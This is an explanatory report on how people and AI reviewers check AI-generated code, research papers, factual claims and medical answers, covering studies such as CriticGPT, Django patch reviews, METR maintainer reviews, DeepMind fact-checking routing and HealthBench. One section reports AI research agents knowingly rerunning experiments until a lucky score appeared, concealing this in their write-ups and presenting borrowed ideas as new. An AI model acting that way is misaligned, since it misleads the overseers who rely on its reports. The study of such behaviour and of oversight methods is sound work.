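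Other contractors then reviewed the code. They had a median of five years' experience with Python, could run the code, and spent about 50 minutes on each example. CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT both still caught many more of the planted bugs than they did. McAleese and colleagues thought the main reason was that the contractors made fewer comments. The contractors also sometimes lacked specialist knowledge, such as how a particular Python library works, and some bugs were hard to spot. OpenAI normally used these contractors to train its models, and McAleese and colleagues say that better reviewers surely exist.

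In another condition, contractors started from CriticGPT's comments and could delete, edit or add to them. These teams caught about as many bugs as CriticGPT alone but made fewer false or trivial complaints. The contractors often deleted comments and less often added any, so they seem to have helped mostly by removing false alarms.

A model can also reduce its own false alarms by making fewer comments, but it then catches fewer bugs. McAleese and colleagues varied the length of CriticGPT's critiques to measure this trade-off. Teams of human reviewers and CriticGPT balanced bugs caught against false alarms better than CriticGPT alone did at any length. The reviewers and the model therefore complemented each other, although CriticGPT is now several generations old.

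CriticGPT was also tested on ChatGPT answers that a contractor had rated "flawless", most of which weren't code. When it claimed to find a problem, contractors who read its critique agreed 24% of the time that the problem seriously lowered the answer's rating. Without critiques, a second contractor gave a similarly poor rating to only 6% of the "flawless" answers. This comparison somewhat overstates CriticGPT's benefit, because the 24% covers only answers in which it claimed to find a problem.

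### What AI reviewers still let through

AI reviewers have improved a lot since then, but they are far from catching everything. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (Shen, Zhang and Wang, 2026) tested three of Anthropic's models from autumn 2026 on 90 patches, or proposed code changes, that AI agents had written for the web framework Django. The patches came from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real problems reported to open-source projects. All 90 had passed the benchmark's tests, but Shen and colleagues counted 55 as wrong and 35 as correct after applying stricter tests and their own checks.

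Each model reviewed each patch at three effort settings, which control how much work the model does before answering. The models could read the whole project and write their own tests, but had no internet access.

| Reviewer | Wrong patches accepted at low effort | Wrong patches accepted at high effort |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 67% | 45% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 65% | 49% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 78% | 51% |

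Across all models and settings, the reviewers rejected wrong patches in 205 of 495 reviews (41%) and correct patches in 27 of 315 (9%). They mostly erred by accepting wrong patches, whereas CriticGPT's weakness was too many false complaints. The difference may be partly due to the instructions, which allowed reviewers to reject a patch only for an unmet requirement or a defect that mattered.

Those rates affect where a person's time would be useful. Shen and colleagues estimate that about 17% of Django patches that pass the ordinary tests are wrong. Out of 1,000 such patches, an AI reviewer with the average rates above would reject about 69 wrong ones and 71 correct ones. A person who rechecked only the rejections could approve the 71 correct ones, much as the contractors removed CriticGPT's false alarms. But the AI would also accept 860 patches, about 98 of them wrong, and someone would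 have to review all 860 to look for those.

The experiment had no human reviewers, so nobody knows how many of the 98 a skilled person would find. How many of them are really wrong is also debatable. For 32 of the 55 wrong patches, the original problem report may not have asked for the behaviour that the stricter test checked. Shen and colleagues had already reclassified seven other patches as correct because they failed only on details such as the name of a helper function. Two of the three researchers work for a company whose software uses AI review, so they had no obvious reason to make AI review look bad.

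Some bugs can't be found from the code alone. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) describes small experiments on sets of five Python functions, each containing one planted bug. AI reviewers caught between 0% and 100% of the bugs, depending on how much knowledge of the code's subject was needed. One function used the wrong method to estimate a rate between known values. In all five attempts, Claude flagged an assumption about the order of the data but declared the function correct. A panel of four models from three families showed a similar range, so adding a second company's model may not help if both lack information about what the code is for.

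Five functions are too few to give a reliable catch rate, but the pattern is what one would expect if side information is missing. A specialist who knows which method the field uses would see the mistake immediately, and a model might too if someone had written the method down.

### Patches that pass the tests and still get rejected

Maintainers, the people who decide what goes into a project, may not want a patch even if it does exactly what the problem report asked. METR (2026), a research organisation that tests what AI models can do, asked four maintainers to review 296 patches written by AI agents. They came from scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest, three of the open-source projects in SWE-bench Verified. The patches addressed 95 reported problems and came from five models released between mid-2024 and late 2025.

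Of the patches, 265 had passed the benchmark's tests. METR included the other 31, which had failed, to check whether the tests were rejecting good patches. This had happened for only one of 27 problems.

The maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the patches that passed the tests, even after METR allowed for inconsistency in their decisions. To measure this inconsistency, METR also gave them 47 patches written by people that the projects had already accepted. The maintainers accepted 68% of these. METR therefore counts a 68% acceptance rate as a score of 100%, so a model whose patches the maintainers accept 34% of the time scores 50%. On this scale, the models scored 24 percentage points lower with the maintainers than with the tests.

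Even after the adjustment, the comparison favors the human patches, which had usually been through rounds of comments and revision before a project accepted them. The agents got one attempt and no feedback, so METR doesn't claim that the models were incapable of writing acceptable patches. Many of the rejected patches were also close to acceptable. The maintainers rated about 85% of the human patches as at least 80% of the way to acceptable. When METR counted any patch that reached that level as a success, the models still scored about half as well as the tests suggested.

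These changes were small, so they left little room for clutter. The human versions altered about 17 lines on average. In an earlier comparison, METR's own staff reviewed one model's work on 18 much harder tasks, for which the human versions altered more than 500 lines. Maintainers might well object to more in patches of that size.

### Bugs, standards and plans

The maintainers gave a main reason for each rejection. Some patches failed to fix the problem or broke something else in the project. Others worked but were badly written, for example because they were too long or didn't follow the project's conventions.

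A reviewer with enough skill and patience can usually find a hidden bug from the code alone, without side information. Finding these bugs is the part of a maintainer's job that better AI reviewers are most likely to take over. In the Django experiment, the models rejected more wrong patches for the right reason when they used more effort, and the average cost per review was less than nine US cents even for Opus.

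A model can infer much, but not all, of a project's unwritten standards from the existing code, such as how the project names things or when it allows a new dependency. METR expects that better prompting would solve many of the problems with code quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved on Claude Opus 4 mainly in code quality, while GPT-5 was substantially worse in this area than Anthropic's models.

Other standards exist only in people's memories and conversations. In an article about flaws in coding benchmarks, OpenAI points out that problem reports and patches often come out of long exchanges between maintainers and contributors. The final code may reflect an agreement that the original report never mentioned. A coding agent or AI reviewer that has only the report can't know about that agreement. A company can give both of them the exchange if it's on a public page, but if it took place on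 a call, the maintainer has to pass it on.

Plans for the project's future are the clearest example of side information, because even a skilled reviewer can't learn them from the code. If a maintainer knows that the team will remove a module in the next release, she should reject a patch that builds on it, even if the patch works well today. METR's form had no separate category for such reasons, and they were unlikely to matter in its study because the maintainers were reviewing fixes for old problems in old versions of the code.

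Whether a patch is acceptable depends partly on the maintainer's decision, because she and her colleagues will have to work with the code. The comparison therefore shows how far the tests fall short of what maintainers want, but it can't show that the maintainers are right to want it. The 15 human patches they rejected suggest that some of their objections came from personal taste or from standards that had changed.

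### Whether reviewers are just rejecting AI

Reviewers may also dislike code because AI wrote it. METR guarded against this by not telling the maintainers who had written each patch. The maintainers may still have recognised some of the human patches, which were already in their projects, or guessed from the style. But open prejudice against AI can't easily explain why they rejected so many AI patches.

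Some reviewers do seem to be prejudiced against code they believe an AI wrote. Iannone, Camporese and colleagues (2026), in *Human Reviewers' Attitudes Toward LLM-generated Security Patches*, asked 111 master's students and 14 professionals to choose the better of two fixes for a security flaw. AI models had written both fixes, but after each choice the researchers told participants that a person had written one of them and let them change their minds. Most participants ignored this information, but there were signs that participants tended to switch to the supposedly human fix, and some admitted that they trusted it more.

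Before they learned who had written the fixes, participants preferred those that explained clearly how they removed the flaw, kept the existing functions working and looked easy to install. A maintainer has good reason to care about all three. The experiment included only 14 professionals, so it provides little evidence about whether experience protects a reviewer from bias.

### Two research papers that their reviewers rejected

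Research is harder to check than code because no test can determine whether a paper is worth publishing. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) gave an AI agent one question from each of two unpublished papers. One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how to control them. The other was how to detect when new tabular data differ from the data a model was built to handle. People who had written the original papers, and so had spent months on the same question, graded the agent's work as if for a leading AI conference.

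The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 of model use, and additional computing power for experiments. They did all the engineering themselves, including running hundreds of experiments and repairing crashed machines. Both papers got clear rejections.

| Score from the original author | Personas paper | Data-shift paper |
|---|---|---|
| Quality (out of 4) | 2 | 1 |
| Clarity (out of 4) | 1 | 2 |
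| Significance (out of 4) | 2 | 2 |
| Originality (out of 4) | 3 | 2 |
| Overall (out of 6) | 2 | 1 |

The agents started with sensible ideas that resembled the authors' own first attempts, but gave up on them after small tests with artificial or hand-picked data and wrote papers about what didn't work. The agent on the second question tried a few ways to detect a shift from a model's internal signals, failed, and concluded that no such signal was useful. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed that paper, called this conclusion "a huge leap".

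The graders knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had already answered the questions in their own way, so they may have been harsher than ordinary reviewers. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge this, and that some of their team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without human help. But the graders praised the agents' literature reviews and found a few minor results interesting, so they weren't rejecting everything. And many of their complaints were about basic weaknesses that a reader could check without sharing their preferred method.

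An AI reviewer made many of the same complaints. The agents could send drafts to a separate copy of the model that saw only the finished paper, and it never recommended acceptance. Like the human expert, it objected that the personas paper used hand-picked traits. It also objected that six failed statistics couldn't prove there was nothing to find. The experts would have added nothing to its verdict on whether to accept these two papers.

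The experts were better at judging which problems mattered. The AI reviewer listed the fatal flaws among many minor ones and usually gave a "weak reject", where the experts gave a "reject" and a "strong reject". The agents responded to the AI reviewer by adding caveats and narrowing their claims when they should have started again. They also gave too much weight to the most lenient of their outside AI reviewers, which had recommended accepting early drafts. An expert who told them on the second day that the data were hopeless might have changed the outcome, but the experiment didn't include such a review.

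Because both papers were bad, a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked just as good. Running the same AI reviewer on the human authors' papers would help show whether it can recognise good work. Human reviewers aren't very consistent either. Kirgis and colleagues cite two experiments in which the AI conference NeurIPS had separate committees review the same papers. The committees disagreed on roughly a quarter of the papers, and a second committee would have rejected about half of the papers the first accepted.

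AI reviewers can also find faults in places human experts wouldn't check. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists judged human and AI reviews of papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. Several were impressed that the AI had read the code behind a paper. One wrote that a human reviewer "would not open up the raw code", and that the problem the AI found there could mean the paper's core data were wrong. Some of the scientists had trouble checking the AI's claims about code. One used another AI tool to check them, and another hadn't read all the code but thought the AI was probably right.

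### Agents that overstate their results

Checking a paper takes longer if its author can't be trusted to report what happened. The research group Epoch AI gave agents a clearly scored task, which was to invent a training method as good as one from a recent human paper that the models had never seen. In the human method, a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Owen and Bye (2026) report in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain, adjusted for how much its own method slowed training. The method from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 didn't improve performance. Each model had 3,000 hours of computing time on specialised chips.

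Both models overstated their results. They repeated nearly identical training runs until one got a lucky score, and their working notes show that they knew this would inflate the result. Fable 5's write-up mentioned the repeats only in passing, and Sol's didn't mention them. Both write-ups also made old ideas sound new. A reviewer who saw only the write-ups could easily have believed them, but Epoch's researchers also had the notes and the records of each run.

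An AI reviewer with the same records might be good at noticing 20 nearly identical runs in a log. The human contribution may be deciding to show the reviewer the log.

Kirgis and colleagues looked for the same behaviour in their agents' records and found no significant cheating. If anything, the agents were too quick to abandon attractive claims. In five cases, a helper agent invented or misreported a result, and the main agent caught it each time. The agents may have had different temptations in the two tasks, because Epoch's had a single number that luck could raise, while a conference paper has to convince a reader in many ways.

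### Newer models on the same kind of work

The data-shift project also failed when Kirgis and colleagues repeated it with a different model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and OpenAI's own agent software. This agent found a real dataset to work with, whereas the earlier agents had relied almost entirely on artificial changes to the data. But its experiments were still too small, and it made no original contribution. It also spent its whole $3,000 budget in just over two days.

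Epoch's task became easier for newer models, because their training data probably included the human paper. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding the human method, without mentioning where the idea came from. Claude Fable 5.1 also tried to rebuild it but gave up after several disappointing experiments. Neither fully matched the original result, so the models had trouble carrying out a known idea as well as coming up with a new one. A reviewer who didn't know the human paper might have given Astra credit for inventing the method.

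Epoch has also judged models on its staff's everyday work, such as planning research projects and designing graphics, by the standards it applies to people. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, October 2026) reported that the two leading models, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met about 65% of the criteria on average. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) then tested six models, including the two in its title, and found that none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

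AI can still speed up research greatly without meeting that standard. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic's models have recently been improving about twice as fast as before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributes most of the acceleration to AI doing AI research. The rejected papers came from agents that had to choose their own direction for six days. A researcher who stops a bad experiment after an hour can get much more out of the same agent.

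## Human raters checking the facts in AI answers

Much of the AI output that people check is smaller than a patch or a research paper. For example, a chatbot company may pay someone to decide whether a single sentence in an answer is true. The newest models still make factual mistakes. *GauntletScore* (2026) cites a leaderboard that measures how often models add unsupported claims when they summarise a document. In October 2026, the latest models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI had error rates between 6.5% and 19.2%, all higher than the 5.6% of a model OpenAI released in April 2025.

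Jain and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether people could improve on a fact-checking AI system. They recruited online workers and gave them a short tutorial and a quiz but no specialist training. The workers were less accurate than the AI. They first rated the sentences without seeing anything from the AI, unlike the contractors who started from CriticGPT's comments.

### Fifty runs for each sentence

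The test used 1,918 sentences from answers that Google's Gemini gave to real users in late 2023 and early 2024. A typical sentence might be that "these elements" act as fertilizers for algae. To check it, a rater has to identify the elements from the rest of the answer, then search the web. A sentence counted as accurate only if every factual claim in it was.

The AI rater was a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro that Jain and colleagues had trained on fact-checks written by skilled people. It split each sentence into separate claims, searched for evidence for and against each one, and quoted the most relevant passages. It then explained what the evidence implied and gave a verdict.

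Jain and colleagues ran the AI 50 times on every sentence and threw out the badly formatted results, which left about 33 per sentence. The most common verdict became the AI's answer, and the share of runs that agreed with it became the AI's confidence. If 20 of 33 runs said "accurate", for example, the confidence was 61%. Confidence could not fall below 50% because there were only two possible verdicts. The AI was right more often when more of its runs agreed, and confidence routing depends on that relationship.

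### Sending 280 sentences to people

The AI judged 87.7% of the sentences correctly. Single raters were right 75.1% of the time, and a majority vote of five or six raters was right 80.6% (an appendix to the paper gives 84.7%). But on the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 62% or lower, people were right 71.3% of the time and the AI 60.5%. Jain and colleagues therefore used the people's answers for those sentences and the AI's answers for the rest.

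| Sentences | Number | Correct with AI alone | Correct with routing |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI confidence above 62% | 1,638 | about 1,513 | about 1,513 (AI) |
| AI confidence 62% or lower | 280 | about 169 | about 200 (people) |
| All | 1,918 | about 1,682 (87.7%) | about 1,713 (89.3%) |

The people's lower overall score didn't matter, because routing used their answers only where the AI did little better than a coin toss.

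The gain was about 30 extra correct answers across the 280 sentences. Raters in later rounds checked about 14 sentences an hour. At that speed, rating each sentence five or six times would take about 110 hours, or more than three and a half hours for each extra correct answer.

Better raters could have raised the combined accuracy to at most 93.5%, which would have required people to be right about all 280 sentences. The AI made about 236 errors, and about 125 of them were on sentences where its confidence was above 62%, which people never saw.

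### Evidence without a verdict

Jain and colleagues then tested whether the AI could help people check the 280 sentences for which its confidence was low. They compared ten conditions, with an average of 72 people in each. One group worked unaided, and eight groups saw different parts of the AI's output. The tenth saw a debate, with one AI-written argument that the sentence was accurate and another that it wasn't.

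The table gives the accuracy of single raters in three of the conditions. The 45% is an estimate from the other figures in its row.

| Help from the AI | All 280 sentences | Where the AI's verdict was right | Where it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and quotations | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| Quotations, reasoning and verdict | 69.8% | 86% | about 45% |

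Search results with quotations were the only kind of help that clearly improved accuracy overall. They helped when the AI's verdict was right and did no harm when it was wrong, perhaps because raters can use a good quotation without knowing what the AI concluded from it. Search results alone made little difference.

Adding the reasoning and verdict led to over-reliance. People did very well when the AI was right, but much worse than unaided people when it was wrong. Showing the verdict with a confidence score also caused over-reliance, even though every score was 62% or lower and the instructions warned that the AI could be mistaken. Showing only the verdict did less harm, and the effect was not statistically significant.

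The debate didn't cause over-reliance, but it didn't help either. Raters had twice as much text to read as in any other condition, and they may have ignored it. Jain and colleagues offered some raters double pay if they got at least 80% of their answers right, but those who saw the AI's reasoning and verdict still over-relied on the AI.

The doctors in the dermatology study by Chanda and colleagues also saw quoted sources, but next to the AI's answer. When a source seemed to support a wrong answer, most doctors who had been right abandoned their correct answer. Sources may therefore be safer when people see them before the AI's conclusion, or without it.

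To get enough ratings for majority votes, Jain and colleagues repeated the evidence condition with 264 people. Their majority vote was right on 84.5% of the 280 sentences, and using it raised the combined accuracy to 91.3%, compared with 89.3% for unaided raters. Some of that two-point difference probably came from experience, because this round was open to people who had taken part before.

### What changed with practice

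In a later round, the same pool of workers checked facts more accurately. Single raters working unaided were right about 82.7% of all the sentences, up from 75.1%. On the 280 doubtful sentences they scored 74.1%, slightly more than the earlier raters had with the AI's evidence. Jain and colleagues attribute the improvement to practice on this task and on other teams' fact-checking tasks, although some of the weaker raters may also have stopped taking part.

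Evidence from the AI no longer made a significant difference, perhaps because the practised raters were already finding similar evidence themselves. The fullest help, which included the AI's reasoning, verdict and confidence, reduced their accuracy on the doubtful sentences from 74.1% to 70.0%.

| Source of answers for the 280 sentences | Combined accuracy |
|---|---|
| AI | 87.7% |
| Practised raters, unaided | 90.3% |
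| Practised raters with search results and quotations | 90.5% |
| Practised raters with the fullest help | 88.9% |

Practice therefore raised the gain from routing to unaided raters, from 1.6 points to 2.6. A company that had tested its assistant only with new raters might have kept using it after it stopped helping.

A better AI would reduce the gain because it would be unsure less often. If its confidence is accurate, it would still be right only 50–62% of the time on sentences where its confidence is 50–62%. If it were unsure about 100 sentences rather than 280, and people still beat it by the same margin on them, the gain would fall from 1.6 points to about 0.6. The remaining sentences would probably be harder for people too.

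### How firm the gain is

The reference answers also came from people. Three specially trained raters judged each sentence, and the majority verdict counted as correct. If the AI found good evidence that those raters had missed, it was marked wrong. Jain and colleagues checked some of the reference answers by hand and found them very accurate. But if the reference answers had wrongly matched people's judgments instead of the AI's on just 15 of the 280 sentences, correcting them would erase the first round's gain.

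Jain and colleagues also chose the 62% threshold using the same sentences on which they measured the gain, a limitation they acknowledge. The threshold still worked with the practised raters' new answers, but that is only a partial check because the sentences and the AI's verdicts were the same. A company would also have to decide whether missing a false sentence is worse than rejecting a true one, which could change who should check which sentences.

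Confidence routing sends a person only the answers a model is unsure about, so it misses errors the model makes confidently. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports an extreme case in which every language model tested did about as well as chance, but was still confident, when judging some kinds of prose without a reference answer.

Agreement between runs can also mislead if the runs influence one another. In *Multi-agent LLM consultation increases agreement but weakens it as a deferral signal*, Nguyen, Kieu and colleagues (2026) had three AI agents answer medical questions separately, read a shared summary of their analyses, and vote again. They measured how well agreement separated right answers from wrong ones, on a scale where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect. Scores were 62 to 69 before the agents read the summary and 54 to 57 afterwards.

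Nguyen and colleagues tested three AI agents on US medical licensing questions. When the agents agreed from start to finish, they were right 81–94% of the time. When one disagreed at first but all three agreed at the end, they were right only 58–63% of the time. Nguyen and colleagues recommend using the first votes to decide which cases go to a clinician. All three of their models were open-weight and well behind the best models of 2026.

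### Newer models and a wider range of tasks

Rishub Jain, who co-led the DeepMind study, also led two follow-ups in 2026. Both used members of the public as raters and set their routing thresholds on separate questions.

*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5-mini on questions about facts, specialist knowledge, long documents and deception. On 952 test questions, the model was right 68.9% of the time, and the majority vote of human raters was right 49.9% of the time. The best rule for routing questions to the model or the raters scored 69.3%, a gain of about four questions over the model alone, which could easily be chance.

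People were right and the model was wrong on only 8.9% of the questions. The model's confidence was a poor guide to which questions these were, and no better than chance on the deception tasks, so the router couldn't rely on it to decide when to use people's answers. People noticed different things from the model, such as attempts to win a user's trust and signs of everyday fraud, while the model was better at spotting technical threats.

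Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, collected a larger set of 3,957 questions on which people and models were more evenly matched. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet was right 65.3% of the time and a majority vote of three people 62.5%. Compared with using the AI alone, routing changes accuracy by

share of all questions where people's correct answer replaces a wrong AI answer − share of all questions where people's wrong answer replaces a correct AI answer.

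People were right and Sonnet wrong on 12.7% of the questions, and the reverse was true on 15.5%. Always using the people's answer instead of Sonnet's would lower accuracy by 2.8 points, while a router that picked the correct source whenever either was right would raise it to 78.0%. But the routers that Shi and colleagues tested were, on average, 0.3 points less accurate than the better of the two sources. Even that average favors routing, because it uses the rule that did best on the test questions in each of 260 comparisons.

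The 12.7% probably overstates what people could add to ordinary work, because Shi and colleagues chose tasks that were hard for models. It is still evidence that people can differ from a model in useful ways. Sonnet's errors overlapped more with those of Google's Gemini than with people's, so adding Gemini would have helped a perfect router less than adding people. In forecasting, by contrast, a second model could supply some of the variety that people used to add.

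People corrected fewer of Sonnet's mistakes when they had its help. Without help, their majority vote was right on 36.7% of the questions that Sonnet got wrong. This fell to 20.6% when people first saw three possible answers from Sonnet, with a reason for each, even though Shi and colleagues had shuffled the answers and hidden Sonnet's confidence to discourage people from simply following it. People's total score hardly changed, because they did better on the questions that Sonnet got right. The researchers couldn't confirm that they had assigned people to the conditions at random, so the help may not explain the whole difference.

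### Specialists and the doubtful cases

Xu and colleagues say that experts might have produced very different results, especially on questions that need specialist knowledge. There is little direct evidence on this so far, and some routing research simply assumes that experts are right. *HyPAC* (2026), for example, divides work between two models and human experts while keeping errors below a chosen limit, but it mostly treats the experts' labels as the truth. Under that assumption, sending a case to an expert can never make the result worse.

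In *AI-assisted Protocol Information Extraction For Improved Accuracy and Efficiency* (2026), a language model extracted information from clinical trial plans, and two experts reviewed the 40 items on which its confidence was lowest. They agreed with the model on 35. Because they reviewed the model's decisions rather than answering separately, some of that agreement could be deference.

*Auditable Clinical Support with Decision Agents* (2026) reports a better result for the first step, finding the doubtful cases. An AI system diagnosed hospital patients, and the researchers used its confidence to flag about half the cases for review by a clinician. The flagged cases included 67 of the system's 71 wrong diagnoses, and 98.5% of the unflagged diagnoses were correct. But about three-quarters of the flagged diagnoses were also correct, so a clinician who replaced each of these with her own would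 improve the result only if she were right more often than that.

The system's confidence was less reliable when its information was poor. In the worst case tested with missing or misleading evidence, its overall accuracy fell to 22.2%, and only 84.3% of the diagnoses it kept were correct. A clinician who had examined the patient might notice that the evidence was wrong, but under this rule she wouldn't review the diagnoses the system kept.

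Trained people may still check facts better than current models. *Beyond fabrication* (2026) tested whether Claude Opus 5.5 could tell if numerical claims in papers by AI research agents were traceable to a source. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect, the model's agreement with the human labels was 0.64, compared with 0.96 between two human annotators. The paper recommends that an automatic checker approve the claims it can and a language model sort the rest for people to review.

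AI models can also use some of what professional fact-checkers know. Chen (2026), in *Standing on the Shoulders of Giants*, turned the published guidelines of the news agency AFP's fact-checkers into instructions that an AI system could consult as it worked. This raised accuracy by 2.2 to 4.8 points, depending on the model. GPT-4o mini with the guidelines scored 3.4 points higher than the larger GPT-4o without them. Fact-checkers whose advantage is a method they can write down could therefore lose that advantage even if no one trains a better model.

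## Expert raters hired to train and grade frontier models

In most professions, much of what experts know is not written down in guidelines like AFP's for fact-checking. AI companies therefore pay doctors, lawyers, engineers and other specialists to put their judgment into a form that a model can learn from. Firms such as Mercor, Surge AI and Scale AI often find the specialists and manage the work.

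Expert training and grading raise the baseline that later experts have to improve on. If a cardiologist teaches a model what a good answer about heart failure contains, the next cardiologist starts with a model that already has some of that knowledge.

### What the companies buy

A tax lawyer hired this way might write prompts, which are questions like the ones her clients ask, along with the documents needed to answer them. She might write model answers for the AI to imitate, or read two of the AI's answers and choose the better one. She might write a rubric, a list of weighted criteria that others can use to grade any answer to the question. She might also try to make the AI fail and then report how she did it.

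Writing rubrics takes a lot of labour. According to *ClinConsensus* (2026), 262 doctors wrote 48,562 criteria for HealthBench, a test of conversations about health that OpenAI released in 2025. That is about 185 criteria per doctor.

Even a few error reports can be valuable. OpenAI says that before it launched a version of ChatGPT for clinicians in 2026, doctors tried 6,924 conversations from their daily work and rated 99.6% of the responses safe and accurate. If so, they found problems in about 28, which probably taught the company more than the rest did.

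Most figures on pay come from the firms themselves. Mercor said in October 2025 that it had more than 30,000 contractors and paid them a total of over $1.5 million a day, at an average of more than $85 an hour. If those figures are right, the average contractor worked about 35 minutes a day, so for most of them the work must have been occasional. Reuters reported in 2025 that Surge AI had revenue of more than $1 billion in 2024, compared with $870 million for Scale AI.

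### Turning three criteria into a reward

In reinforcement learning, a model tries many answers and training makes the better ones more likely. This is straightforward in mathematics, where a program can check the result. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, describe how to do it where no such check exists. A second AI model, the model grader, decides whether an answer meets each criterion in a rubric, and the reward is

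reward = total weight of the criteria met ÷ total weight of all the criteria.

One of their examples concerns a man whose blood has become dangerously acidic. By a standard formula, he needs 780 units of sodium bicarbonate, but correcting the acidity too fast is risky, so the reference answer recommends about 150 units in the first four hours. The table applies three of the rubric's seven criteria to three invented answers.

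| Criterion | Weight | Answer A | Answer B | Answer C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommends about 150 units in the first four hours | 5 | Yes | No | Yes |
| Explains why to give only part of the dose at first | 4 | Yes | No | Yes |
| Shows the calculation | 3 | No | Yes | Yes |
| Reward | | 0.75 | 0.25 | 1.00 |

The training method compares each reward with the average for the same question, which is 0.67 here. It makes answers like C more likely, answers like A slightly more likely and answers like B less likely.

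Answer B recommends all 780 units at once, yet its arithmetic earns it a quarter of the marks. That does no harm in this group, but if every other answer had scored zero, B would have been above average and training would have reinforced it. Experts can guard against this by adding criteria that deduct marks for dangerous advice.

The expert writes the grading criteria before training starts. Gunjal and colleagues sampled 16 answers to each question, so a single pass through 3,500 questions produces 56,000 answers, far too many for doctors to grade. The expert's influence depends on which criteria she thought of, and perhaps less on how she weighted them. When Gunjal and colleagues removed the importance labels from model-written rubrics, the trained model did no worse (38.8% without the labels, 37.2% with them). When they kept only the criteria labelled essential, its score fell to 34.9%.

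### Doctors' answers under doctors' criteria

In April 2026 OpenAI released HealthBench Professional, which tests how well a model answers questions from clinicians. It has 525 cases, and doctors wrote and adjudicated the criteria for each. OpenAI also asked doctors, matched to cases by specialty, to answer the questions themselves with unlimited time and web access. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks* lists the results.

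| Who answered | Score |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 in ChatGPT for Clinicians | 59.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 48.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 47.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 43.8 |
| Doctors | 43.7 |
| Grok 4.20 | 36.1 |

OpenAI's choice of cases should, if anything, have helped the doctors, even though the company built the test and sells the winning product. About a third of the cases came from sessions in which doctors deliberately looked for the models' weaknesses, and the hardest conversations appear 3.5 times as often as they would in a random sample.

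The doctors lost a test whose standard came from doctors. This can happen because it is easier to help set a standard than to meet it alone. Suppose ten points matter in a case and any one doctor thinks of six. Three doctors thinking independently will together list about nine, but each would still score about six out of ten when answering alone.

Similarly, the doctor-written answers in the first HealthBench did not score highly under the doctors' own rubrics. Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues (2026) found this in *Rubricon*, where they had wanted to use the answers as examples of excellence.

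OpenAI also used the first HealthBench to test whether doctors could improve the AI's answers. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark* reports that doctors could improve the answers of models from September 2024, but that their edits no longer raised the scores of the better models available in April 2025. This suggests that within about seven months doctors stopped adding anything the rubrics reward, though they may still have added things the rubrics leave out.

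The models have improved again since April 2026. *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026) gives HealthBench Professional scores of 59.1 for GPT-5.6 Sol and 57.8 for Claude Opus 5, both without extended reasoning. General-purpose models can therefore now match the spring score of OpenAI's specialized clinical version.

### Whether rubrics favour long answers

A doctor replying to a colleague may leave out a warning that any colleague would know. If the rubric includes that warning, she loses the same points as a doctor who didn't know it. A model that lists every possible warning loses no points unless the grading also penalises length.

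HealthBench Professional does penalise it. With scores from 0 to 1 and length in characters, the rule is

adjusted score = score − 0.0000294 × (length − 2,000).

Every extra 1,000 characters therefore lowers the score by about three points out of 100. An answer shorter than 2,000 characters gains less than six points.

The penalty limits padding, but short answers still score worse than longer ones. *MDIA* (2026), which describes a medical system built from several AI agents, grouped the system's answers to the 525 cases by length. Those under 2,000 characters averaged 0.47 because they left out things the rubrics gave marks for. Answers of 2,000 to 3,000 characters averaged 0.68, and answers of 4,000 to 5,000 averaged 0.71. The penalty outweighed the extra marks only beyond 5,000 characters.

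Model graders would be less reliable if they favored long answers for their length alone. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) found that when one answer to a medical question was twice as long as another, it ranked 1.3 places higher on average, and up to three places higher in long conversations. But longer answers may score higher because they contain more relevant content. *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026) also found that longer answers to a question scored higher, then compared two AI models. One wrote about 230 characters per answer and the other about 520, yet their average scores were almost identical (0.875 and 0.868). The graders seem to have rewarded the criteria an answer met and ignored the surrounding words.

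Training on rubrics doesn't necessarily make models wordier. *Autorubric* (2026) trained a small model on expert-curated criteria and found no trend in the length of its answers. In *Health-SCORE*, Yang, Janghorbani and colleagues (2026) report that training on health rubrics did not lengthen answers and sometimes shortened them. They warn that a model could still learn other tricks, such as stock phrases and needless disclaimers.

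Rubrics favour complete answers, which usually need some length. That is probably a good standard for a patient who doesn't know what to ask, but it is less clearly right for a consultant with two minutes between appointments. Part of the doctors' 15-point deficit may therefore reflect a different idea of what a colleague needs. *GAPS* (2025) objects that HealthBench gives no medical evidence for weighting one criterion more than another. Without that evidence, nobody can say how many of the 15 points would matter to a patient.

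### Comparing finished work in GDPval

OpenAI used experts differently in GDPval, a test that Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues described in 2025. Professionals from 44 occupations, with an average of 14 years' experience, turned pieces of their own work into tasks. An engineer might supply a design problem, or a lawyer a request for a brief, along with the files needed to do the job. The tasks took professionals about seven hours on average. Other experts in the same occupation then compared a professional's work with a model's, without being told which was which, and chose the better one or called a tie.

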